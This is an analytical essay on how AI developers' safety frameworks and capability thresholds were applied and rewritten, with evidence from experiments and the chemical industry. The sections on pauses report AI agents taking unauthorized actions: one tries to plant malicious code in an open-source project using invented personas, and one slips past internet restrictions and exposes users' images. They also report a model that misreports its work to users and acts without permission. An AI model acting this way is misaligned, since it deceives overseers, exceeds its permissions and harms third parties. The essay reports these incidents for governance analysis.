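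The comparison with Mythos Preview suggests that a company's own view of the danger can matter more in deciding when to release a model than whether its framework contains a threshold. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for about four months even though it had no cyber threshold, while OpenAI had one and released its model in under four weeks. The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, because by September comparable models were already on the market and both companies had learned more about safeguarding them.

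No developer appears to have publicly attributed a halt in pretraining to a threshold. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gives a model most of its knowledge and takes much of the computing. This is weak evidence that thresholds can't cause a halt, because developers have so far said they reached very few of the thresholds that call for one. A company could also avoid a halt either by preparing its safeguards early or by talking itself into a lower rating, and outsiders would see much the same thing in both cases. Anyone who expects a pause commitment to survive strong competition is therefore relying on argument rather than an example.

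### Pauses that followed incidents

Anthropic also interrupted some of its training that summer because of an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had given AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the agents would do. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

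Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the pause in training there lasted several weeks, while the company built a classifier to monitor for escape attempts. Most of the training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand or a better classifier was ready.

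Weeks after the institute reported its findings, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, so the testers who had recorded the problem could not check the new version before customers had it. This did not breach a threshold, and Anthropic told eWeek that it was working to widen access to the model.

OpenAI paused again in September after an agent doing a search task in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

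Around the same time, OpenAI scrapped the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI's framework sets levels for a model's capabilities, and these were problems with its behavior, so no threshold explains the decision. The company lost one release but planned to train later models from the same base.

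Both companies seem to have acted faster in response to visible failures than to test scores. That makes sense, because a break-in is harder to explain away than a score near a threshold, and it frightens customers and governments. Thresholds were meant to make pacing predictable, but this pattern means that restraint often came after something had already gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

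One developer's pause did little to slow its rivals. After OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

### Automated AI research and the steps of November 2026

The threshold for automated research has the highest stakes, and developers' models may now be close to it. In February 2026, under its old policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals. The company published a report on sabotage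 risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, but it also meant that Anthropic could meet much of the requirement without ever declaring the threshold crossed.

Anthropic's latest risk report, from August, gives some indication of how fast its models were improving. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the 186-page report revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic kept this model, called Model 2, for internal use. The report describes it as only somewhat more capable, without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, as thezvi notes. A modest improvement between two models is weak evidence of the speed of research, which also depends on the time between them and how much computing each one took.

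Later evidence points to faster progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is very close to Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, if METR's measure is comparable. In the company's own example, a normal year brings a ninefold scaleup, so a year at double the rate would bring 81-fold progress. If the true rate were 1.9 times normal, the year's progress would be about 65-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress well enough to be sure which side of the threshold a company is on, yet crossing it would activate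 Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead.

On November 30 Amodei announced several voluntary steps but did not attribute any of them to a threshold. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, paused general releases of new frontier models, and postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. It will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

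The 14-day wait probably sets the company back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and, as Tech Trenches points out, work on alignment and security is exempt. If a new model would make capability research 20% faster, two weeks without it would set that research back by about 2.3 days (14 − 14 ÷ 1.2). If it would double the speed, the setback would be seven days. A 90-day wait would set the research back by 15 days in the first case and 45 in the second. The rule would therefore matter more as AI took over more of the research, which is when Amodei thinks it is most necessary.

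The pretraining delay is the step most likely to have slowed Anthropic down. The company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that the staff it freed helped find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 share filing that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful of the announcement, believes the delay was real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

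The commercial cost so far looks small. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models three weeks before the announcement, so it had new products to sell while it waited. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds had to buy them that day. A late start to pretraining would show up months afterwards, as a delayed or weaker model in 2027. How much that costs Anthropic will depend on what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers release in the meantime.

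## How the frameworks were rewritten as the thresholds came closer

Companies can change thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. A revision that loosens a threshold shortly before a model reaches it may correct a mistake that nobody noticed until the threshold came close, even if it looks like an attempt to avoid the threshold's requirements. The table rates Anthropic's main changes by how they affected the company's obligations, regardless of its reasons for making them.

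| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A wider exception for careless rivals | Looser |
| | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| | A model's ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Looser |
| | A new threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping states' weapons programs | Stricter |
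| | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A security standard that leaves out sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more pause commitment | Looser |
| | No more lower threshold for automated research | Looser |
| | Regular risk reports, which also cover some internal models | Stricter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer definition of automated research | Neither, according to Anthropic |
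| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A new definition of help with novel weapons | Neither |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Automated research no longer counts if overall progress stays steady | Looser |
| | Fewer employees are sure to see the full risk reports | Looser |
| | Anthropic must disclose where it has cut the public version | Stricter |

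Most of the changes that loosened Anthropic's requirements concern what it must do before it can go on, while the 2026 changes that tightened them mostly concern what it must publish and who may check it.

### The exception for rivals

The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe. A footnote in the October 2024 version widened this exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund describe this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research group GovAI that gives their own views, not the group's.

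An ordinary competitor could meet the new condition, which made the exception far easier to use. Many readers seem to have missed it, perhaps because Anthropic kept introducing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the footnote made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. That seems right as a reading of the text, but in practice Anthropic would have had to point to a careless rival and take its case to the government, which is harder than going ahead having made no promise.

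Anthropic made other changes in October 2024 based on a year's experience of running the tests. It had found that a three-month schedule led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also decided that a model able to survive and copy itself without human help, at the level set in the first policy, didn't need safeguards as strong as ASL-3. Reaching that level would now prompt more tests and faster preparation. The company also now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold, whereas the first policy had relied on tests fixed in advance.

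*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two versions, points out a less visible loss. The 2023 policy aimed at containment, which covers escape by the model itself as well as theft of its weights, while the 2024 policy dealt only with security. This made little difference at ASL-3, where the old requirements hardly addressed escape. But escape had become a much more practical concern by 2026, when AI agents were breaking out of their test environments at several developers.

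### Eight days before ASL-3

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before first having to meet it. Until then, the only attackers the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger from novices arises when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model. It argued that a jailbreak that works on every kind of request is more likely than theft to give them that access, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. By May 2025 a model was ready for release, and the staff still disagreed about what the standard required.

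If Anthropic had kept the wording and accepted the stricter reading, it would probably have had to hold back Claude Opus 4. Its 2024 policy had a section on restricting deployment and further training in such cases. On this point, the approaching release seems to have influenced the threshold that was supposed to determine when the model could be released.

### The end of the pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and removed the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start with strong requirements that it could lower if rivals did less, and now starts with weaker requirements that it raises if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might often lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic knew everything about its rivals. When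 it knows little, the strong safeguards stay in place under the old rule, but only the weaker ones apply under the new rule.

Anthropic turned its most demanding security requirement, roughly RAND's level four, into a recommendation to the industry. That level is meant to protect a model's weights from state-backed thieves. The company kept every safeguard it already had, including the ASL-3 protections, and loosened only the requirements for safeguards it had not yet built.

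Two smaller deletions are better evidence about timing. One was the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. On February 10, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that this threshold had been crossed. Two weeks later, it deleted the threshold and the duties attached to it. The deletion saved the company little work that month because it had already published its sabotage report. But if a later model clearly passed the old threshold, that would no longer trigger any duties.

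The other deletion concerned cyberattacks, which the old policy had listed as a capability under active assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Six weeks later, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was skilled at hacking. A poor forecast explains the deletion better than a wish to avoid costly restraint, since a company with that wish would probably not have withheld a model so soon afterwards.

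Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The reports cover internal models that pose significant additional risks. Williams and Freund say no other frontier developer explains such decisions in a structured way. The reports give outsiders much more information about these decisions, but a report can't stop a training run by itself.

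### Redefining automated research

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy merged the two old thresholds for AI research into one. A model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1 and presented this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

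The choice could still matter a lot. In the company's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, and this fully doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve ninefold instead of threefold. With computing power still growing threefold, the total gain would be 27-fold. That would cross a threshold based on productivity, but it is only a third of the 81-fold gain needed to cross one based on overall pace. So version 3.1 was looser than one natural reading of version 3.0, even if Anthropic had always meant the other reading.

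The baseline also changed. Version 3.0 measured progress against the years from 2018 to 2024. By July, Anthropic was comparing it with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. To use invented figures, if progress averaged ninefold a year in the earlier period but reached 12-fold in its fastest sustained stretch, the trigger would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold. The July definition is stricter in one respect, because it also applies if models could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, which the working definition in version 3.0 did not mention.

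Version 3.4 then excluded the case where AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. The timing was awkward, because Amodei later wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. When a doubling may be close, any change that raises the threshold also postpones the commitments that depend on it. An independent body might have made the same decisions, but Anthropic made them all itself, even though it was the company that would have to delay.

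### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The first version, in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. The April 2025 version introduced today's requirements for High and Critical models. It also loosened the framework by adding the rival clause and no longer tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. It is hard to tell whether the new rule on halting development is stricter or looser, because OpenAI judged its own safeguards under both versions.

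OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, and this rewrite could be more informative because it was the first to begin when a model might have reached the Critical threshold. If OpenAI loosens the requirements for Critical models while it has one to sell, that will be strong evidence for the critics, but stricter requirements would count against them.

Google DeepMind has both loosened and tightened its framework. The first version, in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if a model was approaching a critical level before the safeguards were ready. The company loosened the framework in February 2025 by adding that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others did the same. It tightened the framework in September 2025 by adding a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a closely related danger. The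 two companies faced similar rivals and politics, so they probably just judged this risk differently.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added or widened a passage about rivals between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic removed its pause commitment at least ten months later, so that removal can't have prompted the other two companies' changes. Anthropic's 2024 footnote might have encouraged them, but METR had proposed a similar exception in 2023, and all three companies could have taken the idea from METR.

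A developer can also loosen a threshold without editing it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, describes several examples:

- In August 2025, xAI barred the release of models that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a coding model.
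- OpenAI's defense of its GPT-5.3-Codex release depended on the model being unable to work independently for long periods, an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure.
- In February 2026, Google released an update of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new tests after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the tests of the earlier model applied, and later that the company had done additional ones.

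These are one watchdog's interpretations, and the companies dispute some of them. Still, they suggest that thresholds can fail to hold in ways that counting revisions would not reveal.

### The claim about nine of twelve companies

In September 2026, The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* stated that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. No published study appears to support that count.

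Several real studies contain similar numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, but it assessed what they contained, not how they had changed. An earlier METR analysis (2025) compared three early policies with nine newer ones, which would give both a nine and a twelve. Someone may have combined figures like these by mistake, but that is only a guess.

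The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies and found that four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds. Some of the four cited conditions that depend on competitors. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

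The institute is not neutral, since its chair, Max Tegmark, accuses the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff". But The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that seven outside researchers and governance experts determined the rankings. The texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also support much of the finding. That finding is more about the promised response than the thresholds, because a company can keep a threshold and drop its promise to stop there. After Anthropic did this, the reviewers still gave its safety framework a B−, the highest grade in that category.

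### Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic justified its rewrite mainly on collective-action grounds. It now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, not just the risk from one company's models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher identifies the speaker as Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist. The models of races show that whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on how rivals respond.

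Anthropic also said it might be unable to meet some of its future requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could have defined the requirements to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

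The RAND quotation supports this argument less than it seems to, because it is about SL5 and the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations was roughly SL4, one level lower. A company working alone and quickly may be unable to meet that standard either, but the RAND passage doesn't show this.

Karnofsky's third reason was the pressure on companies to conclude that their models had not reached a threshold. He expects risk reports to be more honest now that admitting a high risk has no drastic consequence. Gallagher takes the same pressure as proof that companies shouldn't judge themselves. Both accept that drastic consequences distort a company's judgment, but Karnofsky would remove the consequences, while Gallagher would have someone else make the judgment so that the consequences could stay.

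Finally, the original plan assumed that a model would at some point become visibly dangerous, and that Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But in biology, the company's models stayed in the "zone of ambiguity". Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world. Anthropic also said that the politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

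These reasons are presented separately, but they depend on one another. A security requirement that nobody can meet yet is a problem only if the company can't delay its work until the requirement can be met. Anthropic says it can't, largely because of its rivals. Without rivals, it would also be under less pressure to conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold, though investors would still want a return.

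The long period of uncertainty is a more independent reason, but it better explains why the thresholds failed to rally governments than why Anthropic gave up its own promise. Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty in May 2025 and responded by adding the safeguards early.

### Broken promises and signals to rivals

Critics' first complaint is that Anthropic broke its word. Many expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more but keep its promise to pause. Some say people chose where to work partly because of that promise. Williams and Freund agree that, despite the footnote, Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and didn't correct it. Karnofsky, who never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal, wishes the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment.

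Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted the outcome in July 2024, when they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Because they made this prediction 19 months in advance, it deserves more weight than an explanation found afterwards, but it doesn't show that inconvenience was the only cause.

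Williams and Freund's second complaint is about the signal to other companies. Many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that these companies will now weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports. A pause would also have been a credible warning that Anthropic took the danger seriously. It would have attracted much more attention than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

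The dispute reached a wider public in November 2026, when a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have shared a single objection. But the statement suggests that dropping the commitments damaged Anthropic's reputation, though it took nine months for the damage to become this visible.

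Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite and became more positive after studying it, though their verdict is still mixed. They consider three options for Anthropic: keeping the promise and actually pausing, keeping the promise and relying on the exception for rivals, or dropping the promise openly. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

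This leaves out a fourth option, a smaller promise. Anthropic later kept Mythos Preview from the public for about four months and put off a training run by at least six weeks, so it could evidently accept some delay. It could have promised, for example, to pause for up to three months at the threshold for automated research, whatever its rivals did. That would have been easier to believe than an open-ended promise, and would have given outsiders something definite to check.

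Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, the company should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so, in September and again in November. At the end of November, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, reported that no new laws had followed the first appeal.

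### What the timing can show

Some of the timing could be coincidence. If a company releases a major model every 90 days and revises its policy on random dates, each revision has a one-in-nine chance of falling in the ten days before a release. With eight revisions, the chance that at least one falls in that window is about 61% (1 − (8/9)⁸). The date of the May 2025 revision is therefore weak evidence by itself, but its content is better evidence because the revision loosened the standard that Anthropic was about to apply.

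There are at least four explanations for the looser changes, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What would support it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Costly requirements loosen when rivals are close and return when the company is ahead | Several have loosened; the pause commitment has not returned |
| Learning | Changes follow new findings and go in both directions | This fits many changes to tests and definitions |
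| Bad initial design | The requirements would not have worked even without rivals | This fits the undefined levels and the disputed security standard |
| Political change | Companies loosen their promises after politics turns, and restore them if it turns back | This fits some of the dates |

Learning is most convincing as an explanation when a revision made a threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. In May 2026, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel weapons. The earlier version covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and the new one also covers weapons that could do comparable damage. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace a scarce expert, whereas significant help used to be enough. A company that only wanted to avoid its threshold would have had no reason to include less destructive weapons.

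Anthropic's framework had to change because it was badly designed. The company never fully defined its highest safety levels, and its staff could not agree on what ASL-3 security meant. But Anthropic could have replaced the unworkable requirements with better ones and kept its promise to stop if it failed to meet them. Bad design therefore doesn't explain why it dropped the promise, a decision Anthropic itself attributes to competition.

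Politics can't explain the first of the passages about rivals, because Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, before the US election that brought in an administration more hostile to regulation. Politics may well have contributed to the later changes, as Anthropic says it did. A law that bound every developer would test whether politics and rivals were the real obstacles. If they were, Anthropic should then be willing to restore a firm promise to stop. If it still refused, its own commercial interest would look like the better explanation.

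Another possible motive, fear of being legally held to the text, probably explains little of the February rewrite. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, so the law did not cover the company's more detailed promises even before the rewrite.

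Karnofsky says he considered the 2026 change urgent and wished it had come much sooner. Dated internal drafts would be the most direct evidence of whether Claude Opus 4.6's test results led to the removal of the threshold for entry-level research. If drafts from before the tests already left it out, the results did not cause the removal. If it disappeared only after the results came in, the critics' account would be much stronger. A developer could avoid most of this suspicion in future revisions by applying looser definitions only to models it has not yet begun to train.

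## What experiments and other industries show about restraint among competitors

Developers have reached thresholds only a handful of times, and nobody can rerun those cases with different rivals, so this section looks at repeatable laboratory games and at some older industries that have had decades to keep or break their promises. Four questions help compare this evidence with frontier AI: whether others could see a breach, whether they could punish it, how many parties had to comply, and how much a defector gained.

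### A known danger point and an uncertain one

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, paid 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten about avoiding a shared disaster. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. They learned what the others had bought only after everyone had chosen.

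Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The other half knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel picked it after they had bought their chips. In some groups the loss was uncertain too, and could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

| What players knew exactly | Groups that avoided disaster | Average pledge, in chips | Average contribution, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
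| The danger point and the loss | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| The danger point only | 10 of 10 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| The loss only | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 15.5 | 8.0 |

When the danger point was known, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one player fell far short. When the danger point was uncertain, players pledged slightly more, but at least three quarters of them broke their pledges.

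The payoffs explain most of this. With a known danger point, a player's fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who buys none while the others buy their share saves €6 but gives up €0.75 in returns and triggers the €15 loss, ending up €9.75 worse off. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement. With an uncertain danger point, a group can be sure of safety only if everyone buys all 20 chips, at €11 per player. A player who buys none while the others buy all of theirs saves €11 but gives up €1 in returns and raises the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points, an average loss of €3. That player therefore ends up €7 better off on average.

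When nobody knows where the danger begins, a lab deciding whether to train one more model is in much the same position. The next model probably won't cause a catastrophe, and the lab keeps the profit from it while everyone shares the risk. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology is an example of this uncertainty.

Agreeing on a number would not solve the problem by itself. The groups with an uncertain danger point proposed targets averaging about 166 chips but then bought fewer than 80, because missing the target had no particular consequence. Labs that adopted a common threshold would face the same difficulty unless crossing it carried a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest adding one, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

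Better measurement could also help, but perhaps only if it is very precise. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation succeeds when the uncertainty is small and fails when it exceeds a certain level. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, an expensive chip is worth buying only if it cuts the buyer's expected loss by at least €0.95. That requires the range of possible tipping points to be no wider than about 16 chips (15 ÷ 0.95). Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would still leave players with an incentive to defect.

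Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, which suggests that labs can cooperate without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be. But every player in that game knew that missing the target would be expensive. Barrett's commentary *Avoiding dangerous climate change is possible* describes an earlier game, by Milinski and colleagues, in which groups that missed the target had only a 50% chance of disaster. One group in ten cooperated. In a similar game by Tavoni and colleagues, five in ten avoided disaster, so the result depends a lot on how the game is designed. But a rival that doubts the danger is real seems harder to persuade to cooperate than one that is unsure how large it is.

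An uncertain threshold may still be better than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), which reviews the later experiments. In the 2012 game, the most common contribution under uncertainty was ten chips, the number a player could buy cheaply. Developers have behaved somewhat similarly, adding filters and monitoring much more readily than they have stopped training.

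The game leaves out two important features of AI development. Players could not get ahead of one another by contributing less, whereas a lab that skips a pause gains on its rivals. They also played only once, so they could not respond to a defector, as labs can over months or years.

### Games and role-plays about AI races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a game in which players raced for a prize. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth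 £2, or the two companies shared them if they tied.

Unsafe moves raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Even in the 90% version, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 9 units and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one Unsafe move wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 in total, but has a 10% chance of losing it all, so the average is about 99.

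The researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players did take somewhat more risks in the 10% version, which the researchers added later.

The result most relevant to rivals came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered model, the figure is about 1.3 and narrowly misses significance. Despite the paper's title, the evidence on falling behind is weaker than the evidence on copying a rival. The effect of falling behind is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

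Players in this game saw every move their rival made, and the only way to respond to an Unsafe move was to make one too. If labs also have no other way to respond, showing them each other's breaches could lead to more breaches. But the setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one company's recklessness endangers everybody.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with groups of two to five AI language models as the players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and presenting the same choices differently could change what they did. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and these models should not be treated as stand-ins for companies.

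Role-plays are less controlled but involve people closer to real decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants recommended a course of action for the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Then an American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

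Participants who thought the first side to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. By the time Girven described the program, RAND had run 52 of these exercises across nine scenarios. The two-hour sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per session. The *Infinite Potential* summary doesn't report how many participants took each side, and there was no comparison group, so the exercises are better evidence of how people reason about a race than of how often restraint would prevail.

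RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* offers some evidence on whether outsiders could spot a breach. In its exercises, governments that relied on a developer's own account of its model could not confidently judge the risk.

### Responsible Care, a program without penalties

The US chemical industry has tried something close to today's AI safety frameworks. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

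King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared facilities with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox accounted for fixed differences between firms. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join.

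The association had about 180 members and could expel those that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company that joined and did little saved the money it would have spent on cleaner production, and still shared in any good reputation the others earned.

The study measured emissions, not accidents, which were a large part of what the public feared. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest this may be because the program drew attention to companies outside it.

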